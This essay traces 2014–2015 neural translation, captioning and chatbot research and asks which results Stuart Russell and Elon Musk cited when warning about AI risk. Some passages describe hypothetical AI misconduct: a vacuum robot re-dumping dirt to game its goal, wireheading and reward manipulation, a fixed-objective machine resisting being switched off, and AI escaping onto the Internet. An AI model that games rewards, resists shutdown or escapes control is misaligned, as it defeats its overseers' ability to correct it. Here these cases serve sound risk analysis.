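AlexNet and DQN had a fixed number of inputs and outputs. A sentence can have any number of words, and its translation often differs in length and word order. The standard translation programs of the time split a sentence into phrases, looked up possible translations in a large table, searched for a good combination, and used a language model to check whether the result read like normal text in the target language.

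Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, replaced all of this with two networks. Ilya Sutskever had helped build AlexNet and was now at Google. The first network, the encoder, reads the English sentence one word at a time and produces a vector, a list of 8,000 numbers that represents the whole sentence. The second, the decoder, starts from that vector and gives a probability for each of 80,000 French words. It writes one word, takes that word as its next input, and continues until it produces a marker for the end of the sentence. The program keeps several promising partial translations in case the most likely first word leads to a poor sentence.

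Both are recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every word and pass a set of numbers, the hidden state, from one word to the next. In training, the error signal has to travel back through all these steps and tends to fade on the way, as it does in a deep network with S-shaped curves. A simple recurrent network therefore has trouble connecting words that are far apart.

The long short-term memory unit (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, reduces this problem with a memory cell:

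new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new information

Each gate is a number between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from the current word and its own previous output. Suppose a cell holds 0.8 because the subject of the sentence is plural. If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell still holds 0.8 twenty words later, when the decoder might use it to choose a verb ending. If the network instead multiplied the memory by 0.7 at each word, less than 0.001 would be left by then. A third gate controls how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. Training sets the weights used to calculate all three gates, so nobody has to specify what to remember.

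The Google networks had four layers of these units and 384 million weights, more than six times as many as AlexNet. Training them on 12 million pairs of sentences took about ten days on eight graphics chips.

### How good were the translations?

Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures how much a program's wording overlaps with a human translation. It calculates the share of the program's single words that also appear in the human version, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for translations that are too short.

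Suppose the human translation is "the cat sat on the mat" and the program writes "the cat sat on a mat". Five of its six words match, along with three of its five pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three runs of four:

BLEU = 100 × (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 53.7

One harmless word change can lower a BLEU score by nearly half. BLEU is useful for comparing programs over thousands of sentences, but a score of 35 doesn't mean that 35 per cent of the sentences are correct.

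The Google team tested its program on English news that it translated into French. One trick made a surprising difference. When the encoder read the English sentences backwards, the score rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Take "Paul speaks slowly", which in French is "Paul parle lentement". In normal order, the network sees:

```
Paul speaks slowly → Paul parle lentement
```

Each French word comes three places after its English partner. With the English reversed, the order is:

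```
slowly speaks Paul → Paul parle lentement
```

The distances are now one, three and five. The average is still three, but the words in the first pair are next to each other, so the network can easily learn that they belong together. Sutskever and colleagues thought that learning this close connection helped the network learn the more distant ones, though they said they didn't have a complete explanation. Reversal also helped with long sentences, which they had not expected.

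Averaging the predictions of five such networks raised the score to 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a standard phrase-based program. This was the first purely neural system to clearly beat a phrase-based one on a large translation test. But a single network still scored lower than the phrase-based program, and the best system in that year's translation contest scored 37.0. The networks also couldn't write any word outside their list of 80,000. In a sentence about Audi board member Ulrich Hackenberg, the program replaced his surname with a marker for an unknown word.

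### Attention

The Montreal group had developed a similar encoder and decoder a few months earlier. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, kept the phrase-based program and used their networks only to rate how well each pair of phrases in its table matched. They also designed a simpler unit than the LSTM, with two gates. The networks raised the program's score from 33.3 to 33.9, and adding a neural language model raised it to 34.6.

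When the group used its networks alone to translate whole sentences, quality fell as the sentences got longer. The encoder has to fit every sentence, whatever its length, into the same number of values. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) suggested that the encoder might be dropping some parts of a long sentence to keep others.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck. Their encoder keeps a separate vector for every English word, which also carries information about the words around it. Before writing each French word, the decoder gives every English word a score for how relevant it is at that moment. Softmax, the formula that AlexNet used for its categories, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The decoder then uses the weighted average of the vectors:

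context = weight₁ × vector₁ + weight₂ × vector₂ + …

To translate "the" in "the man slept" into French, the program also has to use the word "man", because the choice between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'* depends on the next word.

| English word | Score | e^score | Weight | First number in its vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| man | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| slept | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 | −1.0 |

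The first number of the context is (0.60 × 0.5) + (0.37 × 1.0) + (0.03 × −1.0) = 0.64, and the program calculates the others in the same way. Because "the" and "man" both contribute, it can correctly write *l'* before *homme*. For the next French word, it calculates new scores and a different average. The researchers called this attention. The program learns to assign the scores during the same training as everything else, so nobody tells it which words correspond.

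The weights also show which English words the program used for each French word. In translating "European Economic Area", it used "Area" for *zone*, then moved back one word at a time, to "Economic" for *économique* and "European" for *européenne*.

Attention helped most with long sentences. One test sentence was about a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital based on his status as a health care worker there. The network without attention translated the beginning correctly but replaced his status as a health care worker with his state of health. Over the whole test, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. The phrase-based program still scored higher, at 33.3, mainly because the network's vocabulary had only 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored 36.2 and the phrase-based program scored 35.6.

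These results all come from the same test:

| System | Built by | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Single network with attention | Bahdanau and colleagues | 28.5 |
| Single network, English reversed | Sutskever and colleagues | 30.6 |
| Phrase-based program | Baseline | 33.3 |
| Phrase-based program with neural scoring | Cho and colleagues | 34.6 |
| Five networks, English reversed | Sutskever and colleagues | 34.8 |
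| Phrase-based program, with the five networks re-ranking its output | Sutskever and colleagues | 36.5 |
| Best contest system of 2014 | University of Edinburgh | 37.0 |

In 2014, then, neural networks were more useful as an addition to the older method than as a replacement for it.

### Captions for photographs

The decoder's starting vector can also come from an image. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) replaced the encoder with a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers used photographs that people had captioned to train an LSTM to turn the numbers from the network's last hidden layer into a description. The system could then write "A man throwing a frisbee in a park" for a photograph it hadn't been trained on.

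On one large set of photographs, the program's captions got a BLEU score of 27.7, while captions by people got 21.7. But human raters, who graded captions from 1 to 4 on a smaller set, preferred those by people, which averaged 3.89 to the program's 2.37. BLEU rewards common phrases, and 80 per cent of the program's first-choice captions appeared word for word in its training data. The program had learned to choose a stock sentence that suited the photograph, which is useful but much less than describing whatever is there.

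*Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Li, 2014) reported similar work at Stanford. Fei-Fei Li called the work "an important milestone" in an interview with the university's news service (Abate, 2014). Business Standard's *A software that reads images as humans do* mentioned "chilling possibilities for surveillance", since software that understands pictures could watch the output of many cameras. That worry is about how people might use the program, and doesn't depend on the program having goals of its own.

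### A chatbot trained on film subtitles

In *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015), Vinyals and Le applied the translation method to conversation, treating a remark as the input and the reply as its translation. They trained one version on chats from a computer helpdesk and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles.

The helpdesk version could sometimes solve a problem. When one user couldn't connect to the company network, it asked about the operating system and the error message, then gave the address of the right page. It asked another user whether the machine ran Windows XP or Windows 7 after the user had already said Linux.

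The version trained on subtitles answered that Skywalker is a hero, that a cat has a tail and cannot fly, and that two plus two is four. But it also answered that a spider has three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two. When asked about its job, it answered that it was a lawyer, but when the question was worded slightly differently, it answered that it was a doctor. It gave the purpose of life as "to serve the greater good" and the purpose of living as "to live forever".

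Such replies are poor evidence of a mind with aims, though they might sound like the beginnings of one. The network had trained on film dialogue, in which people often talk this way, and it was trained only to predict the next line. Vinyals and Le pointed out that people are not trying to do that when they talk, and that nothing in the design kept the answers consistent. The samples do show that the program could do more than look up stored replies, since most of the questions were not in its training data, and it did so without being given rules of grammar or facts about cats.

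The researchers chose which conversations to print, so their comparison with CleverBot, an older chatbot, is better evidence of quality. Four people judged both programs' answers to 200 questions, and a result counted if at least three agreed. The new program clearly won, although CleverBot was a weak chatbot. The judges preferred the new program on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60, called 20 a tie, and disagreed about the rest.

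### One method for many tasks?

The work of 2014 and 2015 was evidence that each ability doesn't need its own invention. Vinyals and Le adapted a translation model to conversation without major changes to the design, and an image network could replace the English encoder. How soon AI might become generally capable depends partly on whether abilities share methods in this way. If recognising speech, translating and conversing all needed different ideas, progress on one would be little evidence of how soon the others would follow.

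The generality had limits, since each program did only one task and needed its own training. Researchers still had to find tricks such as reversing the input, and the most accurate speech system relied on a lot of specialised engineering. All these tasks also had huge collections of transcripts, translations or captions to serve as correct answers. Sutskever and colleagues expected their method to work on many other problems "provided they have enough training data", but no such collection existed for some of the abilities that matter most to AI risk, such as long-term planning.

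In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy listed the Switchboard results, sequence-to-sequence learning, attention and captioning among the signs that deep learning might apply to many problems. He used these results in an argument about how soon very powerful AI might arrive, though he acknowledged that deep learning's spread to new tasks had "not often yielded human-comparable performance". He wrote this in May 2016, after AlphaGo. The January 2015 open letter on AI research priorities mentioned speech recognition and machine translation only as fields that had made progress, without naming a program.

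The translation networks look more important now than they did then. In 2017, another Google team introduced the transformer, which drops the recurrent network and relies on attention to connect the words of a text. Because it doesn't have to process training text one word at a time, it makes much better use of graphics chips and can learn from far more data. Today's language models are mostly transformers, and they still produce text as the 2014 decoder did, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In 2015, though, the best-known chatbot of this kind could not reliably subtract two from ten, and people who now remember these papers as an early warning do so with hindsight.

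## Which results did Stuart Russell cite?

Stuart Russell raised the question of AI risk in print in 1994. In 2014 he said several times that AI was advancing fast, mostly without giving examples. The first deep-learning result he is on record as citing as a reason for concern is DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, which he named in April 2015.

Other researchers could not easily dismiss Russell as an outsider. He and Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Henshall reported in a 2023 TIME profile of Russell that 1,547 colleges and universities use it.

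### The question in the 1994 textbook

The first edition of the textbook has a section headed "What if we do succeed?" Russell told Quanta Magazine that people in AI "weren't really thinking about that very much", probably because success seemed too far away. The section borrows a scene from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which the hero asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if they were right, a question none of them seems to have considered. Russell and Norvig thought that asking AI researchers "What if you succeed?" could cause similar confusion.

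They also mentioned two futurists, Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec, who had suggested that humanity's survival might matter less once humans had created something more intelligent. "Something to think about, anyway," they added. The tone is light, but Russell later included the full passage on the slides for a lecture, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*.

In the late 1990s, Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most people in the field had no interest in the long-term effects of major advances. He recalled this in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that was looking into the social effects of AI.

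### 2014: fast progress, few examples

By the time of the GiveWell conversation, Russell was on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. He said that the case for putting off work on AI risk was weaker than it had been five to ten years earlier, because progress had accelerated "in many subareas of AI" and the design of autonomous systems had advanced. He also said that the pressure to improve AI would grow, because a company could gain billions of dollars from a marginal improvement in an algorithm.

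This claim is about general progress. DeepMind had described DQN less than three months earlier and Google had just bought the company, but neither event appears in the notes. The notes are GiveWell's summary of the main points, so Russell may have named systems that the note-takers left out.

One of Russell's remarks about reinforcement learning in general anticipates what he later said about DQN. He argued that if nobody can write down a goal that captures what people want, teaching the machine by rewarding good behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Somebody must still define when the reward arrives, so Bostrom's paperclip argument applies to a taught goal as much as to a written one.

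Two months later, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) gave some examples in *Stephen Hawking*, an article for the Independent on 1 May: self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. Their co-authors were the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The film *Transcendence*, about a superintelligent machine, prompted the article.

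The quiz-show win and the assistants count as cited results, but the article in The Independent did not present any of them as a product of deep learning. It did not mention that the assistants relied on speech recognition, which deep learning had improved a great deal since 2011. The article had four authors, and it is impossible to tell which of them chose the examples. It called the examples "merely symptoms" of an arms race in information technology and said they would probably look minor beside what the coming decades would bring.

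The journalist Andrew Leonard, quoted in Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, objected that these inventions came mostly from cheap sensors and faster data-processing, and that real machine intelligence was hardly closer than it had been twenty years before. His objection is reasonable for self-driving cars and Siri, but it would have been harder to make about AlexNet or DQN, which had learned for themselves much of what engineers used to design by hand. Hawking and his coauthors therefore had better evidence available on this point than they used.

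In November 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked the discussion of AI risk on Edge, a website where scientists debate. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) described fear of AI as a kind of religious mythology laid over a set of useful techniques. Edge's editor wrote that press reports of remarks by Musk and Hawking had prompted Lanier's comments, and that Bostrom's new book had also informed the conversation.

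Russell's reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", names no AI system and takes its historical example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is near. Russell claimed only that a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" was enough to justify concern.

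His argument was about objectives. FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, reprinted its central passage. Suppose a machine chooses values for n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them. Russell wrote that it will often push the others to extremes. Take a machine that divides 100 fields between wheat and forest, for people who value both:

value to people = √wheat + √forest

The best division is 50 fields of each, which gives 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.1. If the designers mention only wheat, the machine plants wheat in all 100 fields. The value to people falls to 10, and the forest is gone, although nobody asked the machine to remove it. Russell also repeated the argument that Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. He called for the field to change its goal from intelligence alone to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". Value alignment here means making a machine's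 objective match what people actually want.

Russell also described progress in general terms. According to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), he said that research was accelerating and that senior researchers were considerably more optimistic than even a few years earlier, which called for correspondingly more concern.

### The open letter of January 2015

Russell drafted an open letter on AI research and signed it first. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it on 11 January for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose founders include the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. The text, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), lists six areas of "remarkable successes":

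- speech recognition
- image classification
- autonomous vehicles
- machine translation
- legged locomotion
- question-answering systems

The letter names these fields but no specific program or experiment, so it too makes a claim about general progress. Deep learning had brought large gains in speech and image recognition and was beginning to do so in translation. Progress on self-driving cars, walking robots and question answering had come mostly from other methods. The letter credits the successes to shared theory, data and computing power, and doesn't mention neural networks.

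The list omits games and reinforcement learning, which is a little surprising because DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, all signed. The first DQN paper had been public for over a year, though the *Nature* paper was still a month away. Hinton, Sutskever, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who led the Montreal translation work, also signed.

The letter was meant to attract signatures, which may explain its caution. It describes AI research as "progressing steadily", while Galef's announcement uses the phrase "rapid progress". It refers to "potential pitfalls" and doesn't mention extinction. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had reported their colleagues' scepticism about an intelligence explosion in 2009, could sign it without contradicting themselves. A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone shared Russell's worries.

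### What the research priorities took from machine learning

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), a twelve-page document that accompanied the letter, cited 95 works. None is the AlexNet paper, a DQN paper or a paper on sequence-to-sequence models. The drafters almost certainly knew about DQN, since Hassabis had commented on a draft.

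They did use ideas from machine learning, most of them older and more theoretical. One was the mathematical guarantee that a trained program will do well on new examples. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark complained that such guarantees mostly cover unrealistic cases and even then need "prohibitively large sample sizes". A simple textbook version, for a program that has made no mistakes in training, is:

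examples needed = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

H is the number of different programs that training could produce, ε is the error rate to rule out, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. AlexNet had 60 million weights. If each takes 32 bits, ln H is 60 million × 32 × 0.693, or about 1.3 billion. To guarantee an error rate below 10 per cent, the formula requires about 13 billion labelled photographs, some 11,000 times as many as AlexNet had. AlexNet worked quite well with the photographs it had, although this kind of theory could not have guaranteed that.

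The document also cites three works on checking the behaviour of neural networks, published between 2006 and 2010, before AlexNet. It raises the question of how a program's learned version of a human concept would carry over to "radically new contexts", and notes that little work had been done on this. The references also omit the adversarial examples of December 2013, photographs altered so slightly that the change was tiny, yet a network labelled them "ostrich". These would have been direct evidence that learned concepts can fail in unexpected ways.

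The drafters reused an example from Russell's textbook to show how a goal can go wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. A related problem is that a very capable machine trained by rewards might learn to manipulate the reward signal. The drafters cited Bostrom's book for this, although DQN would have been a useful example.

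They argued that a "non-negligible" probability of success is enough to justify a modest research effort, just as home insurance makes sense even if the house will probably never burn down. This argument depends little on recent results, and they did not claim that human-level AI was near. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a revision for AI Magazine, still listed the same six successes, although DQN had been famous for months when the magazine's final issue of 2015 came out.

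### DQN in the Quanta interview

Russell spoke to Quanta Magazine in March 2015, a few weeks after the *Nature* paper, and the interview appeared in April. By then, about 300 research groups had applied for grants under the Musk-funded programme that followed the open letter. DQN comes up repeatedly in the interview, and Russell used it to make several points.

Russell's most quoted remark is about how quickly DQN learned to play video games: "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed." DQN needed the equivalent of 38 days of play for each game, not hours, but the comparison still holds because a five-week-old baby who was good at Breakout would also be alarming. However, the baby would also be learning to see, grasp and recognise its parents in that time, while each DQN network learned only one game.

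Russell also used DQN in the interview to explain what it means for a machine to have a fixed goal. He thought it would be fairly easy to prove that DQN, as written, could never change its goal of raising the score. A machine with a robot arm, however, could reach into the console and alter whatever produces the number on the screen, which is known as wireheading. DQN was safe from this because it could only make moves inside the game. Russell said it is much harder to prove that a machine able to tamper with its score would never do so.

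Russell was just as interested in what DQN lacked. He estimated that a person performs about 20 trillion physical actions in a lifetime, and that his trip to the conference took 1.3 billion of them. People plan such a trip in large steps, such as booking a flight or taking a taxi, and fill in the details later. Russell said that DQN did not seem to form such abstract actions. A person stuck in a game thinks of unlocking a door, which means fetching the key, but a program without the idea of unlocking a door "can't really ever make progress on that task".

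Russell didn't name a game, but the description fits Montezuma's Revenge, on which DQN scored zero. DQN's discount also made rewards more than about 450 moves ahead almost worthless, and 450 is far short of 1.3 billion.

Russell saw this failure as a reason for concern as well as reassurance. He said the problem was "certainly not impossible" and that solving it would bring another big increase in what machines can do. If researchers solved two or three such problems, one of which DQN had helped him identify, he could see no major obstacle to human-level AI.

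When the interviewer asked directly what worried him about human-level AI, Russell didn't mention DQN. He returned to the 1994 textbook, then discussed the intelligence explosion and finally value alignment, which he called the most convincing argument. His examples were Bostrom's paperclips and a household robot that cooks the cat because the fridge is empty and the children are hungry.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

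Russell proposed having machines work out what people want by watching them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward and searches for the behaviour that maximises it, as DQN did with the score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. Russell's example was a robot that watches its owner get out of bed, grind "some brown round things in a very noisy machine", do something complicated with steam and hot milk, and then look happy. The robot should conclude that coffee is part of what its owner values in the morning.

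The robot has to rule out other explanations. Perhaps the owner likes the noise. Suppose that one morning there is coffee in the cupboard that is already ground. An owner who wants coffee would skip the grinder nine times out of ten, and an owner who wants noise would skip it one time in ten. If the robot starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely and then sees the owner skip the grinder:

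probability of coffee = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90 per cent

After a second such morning, the figure is 98.8 per cent. The nine in ten allows for people not always acting in their own interest. Russell listed this on his slides as one of the difficulties, along with differences in values between people and cultures. He was optimistic mainly because there is so much evidence, since books, films and the web are full of human actions and other people's reactions to them.

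Behaviour alone never fully determines what reward a person is pursuing. A reward that is zero whatever happens would fit anything the person does, because it makes every action equally good. The method therefore needs assumptions about which rewards are plausible. The coffee story raises another problem, since the robot should learn to make coffee for its owner rather than to want coffee for itself. In his slides, Russell proposes a cooperative version, in which the person and the machine both try to achieve what the person wants and the machine starts out very unsure what that is.

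Later he made this uncertainty the centre of his approach. In an interview with Carnegie Council (2020), he said that a machine with a fixed objective would never let anyone switch it off, because then it would fail, but a machine unsure of its objective has a reason to allow it. Suppose a robot believes its plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of costing 20:

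go ahead regardless: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

let the owner stop it: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Leaving the off switch alone is worth twice as much. The advantage shrinks if the owner often misjudges which plans are harmful, and disappears if the robot is certain that its plan is good.

Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in a 1998 paper, long before the deep-learning results, and published algorithms for it in 2000 with Andrew Ng, later the head of Baidu's research. The January 2015 document cites both papers and says only that the method "may offer a viable approach". Russell used DQN as a well-known program to contrast with it.

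### Did DQN cause his concern or illustrate it?

| Date | Statement | What Russell named | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Textbook | No result | Question about success |
| February 2014 | GiveWell conversation | "Many subareas", autonomous systems | General-progress claim |
| May 2014 | Independent article | *Jeopardy!* win, phone assistants, self-driving cars | Cited results, not presented as deep learning |
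| November 2014 | Edge reply | No system | General-progress claim |
| January 2015 | Open letter | Six fields | General-progress claim |
| April 2015 | Quanta interview | DQN | Cited result |

Russell's concern predates DQN, though DQN may have made it more urgent. Quanta wrote that "increasingly rapid advances" had done so, but those are the magazine's words, and they refer to advances in general. Russell's silence about DQN through 2014 doesn't prove much, since the newspaper article and the set of notes are both short. The research document is better evidence that DQN was not central to his thinking at the time, because it has 95 references and doesn't mention DQN even in a passage about machines that manipulate their rewards.

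Russell's later accounts of how he changed his mind don't name DQN as a cause either. Henshall wrote that the question of success began to preoccupy Russell about ten years before the 2023 profile, and that an email from Human Rights Watch in 2013 led him to campaign against autonomous weapons. Russell keeps that campaign separate from his worry about losing control of AI, because such weapons can kill huge numbers of people without being very clever. *AI and Uncertainty* describes another turning point, on a winter evening in 2014. Russell was on the Paris Metro, going to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that AI should serve moments like that one, which nobody could write down as an objective. de Quetteville tells the same story. Both versions were told years later, and people tend to tidy up their memories of such moments, but Russell had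 no obvious reason to leave out a famous program if it had shaken him.

*Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book, makes the same case as the Edge reply at greater length. It criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. In interviews about the book, Russell used deep learning mainly to illustrate this fault. He told Carnegie Council about a Google program that had labelled a photograph of a person as a gorilla. Its makers had trained it to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats every mistake as equally bad. The ImageNet challenge counted errors in the same way. With about 20,000 categories of object, there are 400 million possible confusions (20,000 × 20,000), and nobody has ever written down how bad each would be.

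He was also sceptical about how much the results had shown. In Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, he accepted that convolutional networks had brought huge gains from about 2010 to 2012, but said people were "over interpreting the success of our systems". Researchers had found that some image classifiers did just as well when they saw only the border of a photograph, not the object. In 2020 he had "no doubt" that the technology of the day would not exceed human intelligence unless researchers solved several open problems, including how to make decisions over long timescales, which he had seen as a weakness of DQN.

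Progress in general is more likely to have influenced him, at least on timing. In February 2014 he gave it as a reason to act. His undated lecture slides list "Deep learning in speech, vision, RL" (reinforcement learning) under the heading "Progress is accelerating", along with two advances from other branches of AI. He gave a lecture with the same title as the slides in Cambridge in May 2015. Its abstract, reprinted in Krakovna (2015), *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, begins with the warnings of Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates instead of with a result. Similarly, in 2023, after several years of much faster progress, he told Henshall it now felt "much more likely" that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe.

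Most likely, the results of 2012 to 2015 together helped persuade Russell that a question he had asked in 1994 had become urgent, and DQN gave him a vivid way to explain it. He also mentioned self-driving cars, commercial investment and Bostrom's arguments, and we can't separate their effects from that of deep learning based on what he said at the time.

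## Which results did Elon Musk cite?

Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, got more press attention for his warnings about AI in 2014 and 2015 than anyone else. In his recorded statements from those years, he talked about how fast AI was advancing and named one laboratory, DeepMind, where he thought people could see it happening. He did not mention DQN, AlexNet or the ImageNet challenge by name in any of them. Later accounts trace his worry to a 2012 conversation with DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, about a year or more before the company first described its Atari program.

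### The warnings of 2014

Emerj, an AI research and publishing company, compiled a list of Musk's own statements about AI because most articles about his views quoted other articles. The earliest comes from an interview for Inc. magazine in April 2014, three months after Google bought DeepMind. It was partly a joke about the name of SpaceX's data centre, Cyberdyne Systems, which is also the name of the company behind the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

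On 17 June Musk told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and in Vicarious, another AI start-up. He wasn't looking for a profit, and said he liked "to just keep an eye on what's going on" (Weiss, 2014, *Elon Musk*). When the surprised presenters asked what the danger was, he brought up *Terminator*, and when they asked what anybody could do about it, he said he didn't know. The investments meant he could learn about new results early, but he didn't describe anything he had learned.

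In August he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He also hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a much larger program. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reports that he also suggested James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which argues that AI could threaten human existence. Musk had discussed the subject with Bostrom before *Superintelligence* came out.

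At a Vanity Fair event on 6 October, Musk said that most people, even in Silicon Valley, didn't understand "just how quickly machine intelligence is advancing". When the interviewer asked why that was dangerous, Musk gave the example of a self-improving superintelligence with the goal of getting rid of spam email. The best way to achieve that might be to get rid of people. This is Bostrom's paperclip argument with a different goal.

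Later that month he spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). CSER, whose advisory board he had joined, quoted him as guessing that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He wanted some regulatory oversight, perhaps international, and compared AI developers to the man in stories who summons a demon and is sure he can control it. Headlines repeated the comparison, including Time's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014). The comparison is about control and does not depend on any recent AI result.

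### The deleted comment on Edge

Musk came closest to giving evidence for his claims about speed in November 2014, in a comment on the website Edge replying to Jaron Lanier's essay on the myth of AI. *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, preserves the text. Musk wrote that AI was advancing at a pace "close to exponential", and that nobody without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" could have any idea how fast that was. He added that he didn't mean narrow AI, which does only one kind of task.

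The comment soon disappeared, within minutes according to Business Insider's *ELON MUSK*. Some LessWrong readers suspected a hoax. Others then found a news article reporting that Musk had written it but hadn't meant it for the website, and that he planned to write something longer. The comment is therefore good evidence of what he thought, though he might have worded a public statement more carefully.

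Musk named only DeepMind, not any of its programs. He may have had DQN in mind, since it was the laboratory's best-known program, but it isn't clear whether he would have counted it as narrow AI. Its learning method was general, but each trained network could play only one game. Two LessWrong readers guessed at what was behind the comment. One wondered whether Musk had seen something at DeepMind that the public hadn't, and the other pointed to the company's published work on reinforcement learning and on neural Turing machines, which are networks with a separate memory.

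Musk's own exposure may also have been out of date. He was no longer a DeepMind shareholder when he wrote the comment, because Google had bought out the company's investors ten months earlier, in January. He may have stayed in touch with people there, and he still had his stake in Vicarious.

Musk didn't say what was growing exponentially either. Something improves exponentially if it gets better by about the same percentage every year. The winning error in the ImageNet challenge fits that description fairly well, since it fell by 36, 29 and 43 per cent in 2012, 2013 and 2014. But sorting photographs is the kind of narrow task he had excluded, and nobody had a similar series of measurements for general intelligence.

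### Was his forecast right?

Musk also wrote in the comment that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was "in the five year timeframe", and added "10 years at most". Those periods ended in November 2019 and November 2024.

The rest of the comment suggests that he meant an AI system getting out of its makers' control. He wrote that the leading companies recognised the danger and believed they could prevent bad superintelligences from "escaping into the Internet". The forecast would clearly have come true if a system had got out of control before November 2024 and caused a disaster, or come close to causing one. No such disaster happened. Years later, one reader wrote in the LessWrong discussion that the prediction was, happily, wrong.

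Musk's phrase "something seriously dangerous" could also cover harms that don't involve superintelligence. One reader said in 2014 that he would count the forecast as correct if AI helped black-market chemists invent drugs faster than regulators could ban them, or if it eliminated a tenth of all jobs and caused social unrest. Another replied that these were ordinary problems with technology, like road deaths after the invention of the car. The second reader was closer to Musk's meaning, because Musk was worried about AI escaping, which isn't a concern with a program that replaces jobs.

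The word "risk" makes the forecast harder to judge. Suppose Musk meant that there was a 10 per cent chance of a disaster within ten years, and a sceptic thought the chance was 1 per cent. Musk would then have expected ten quiet years with a probability of 90 per cent, and the sceptic with a probability of 99 per cent:

0.90 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.91

Ten quiet years would hardly favour the sceptic at all. But if "10 years at most" meant that Musk was 95 per cent sure of a disaster, he gave ten quiet years a chance of only 5 per cent:

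0.05 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.05

If Musk's "at most" meant he was 95 per cent sure, the years without the event he predicted are evidence against his forecast by about 20 to 1. The phrase sounds much more like 95 per cent than 10, so the forecast is best counted as wrong about the date. This is only weak evidence about how dangerous AI could become later.

Musk was much closer to right about speed. In 2014, a LessWrong reader with a technical background had objected that the remaining obstacles to AI that could do any task would take far longer than five or ten years to overcome, and the best chatbot of 2015 answered that a spider had three legs. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), published in the New York Times, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on an advanced biology test in August 2022, less than eight years after Musk's comment. The field also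 had a history of forecasts that set dates too early. Another reader recalled a 2002 interview in which Yudkowsky said that, a few years earlier, his actual guess for the singularity had been between 2008 and 2015.

### Ten million dollars and a list of statements

In January 2015 Musk attended the Future of Life Institute's conference on AI, which led to the open letter that Russell drafted. CSER (2015) announced on 15 January that he was giving $10 million for research grants, which the institute would administer. Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, said the purpose was to keep AI beneficial to humanity. Musk said he gave the money because leading AI researchers considered safety important and he agreed.

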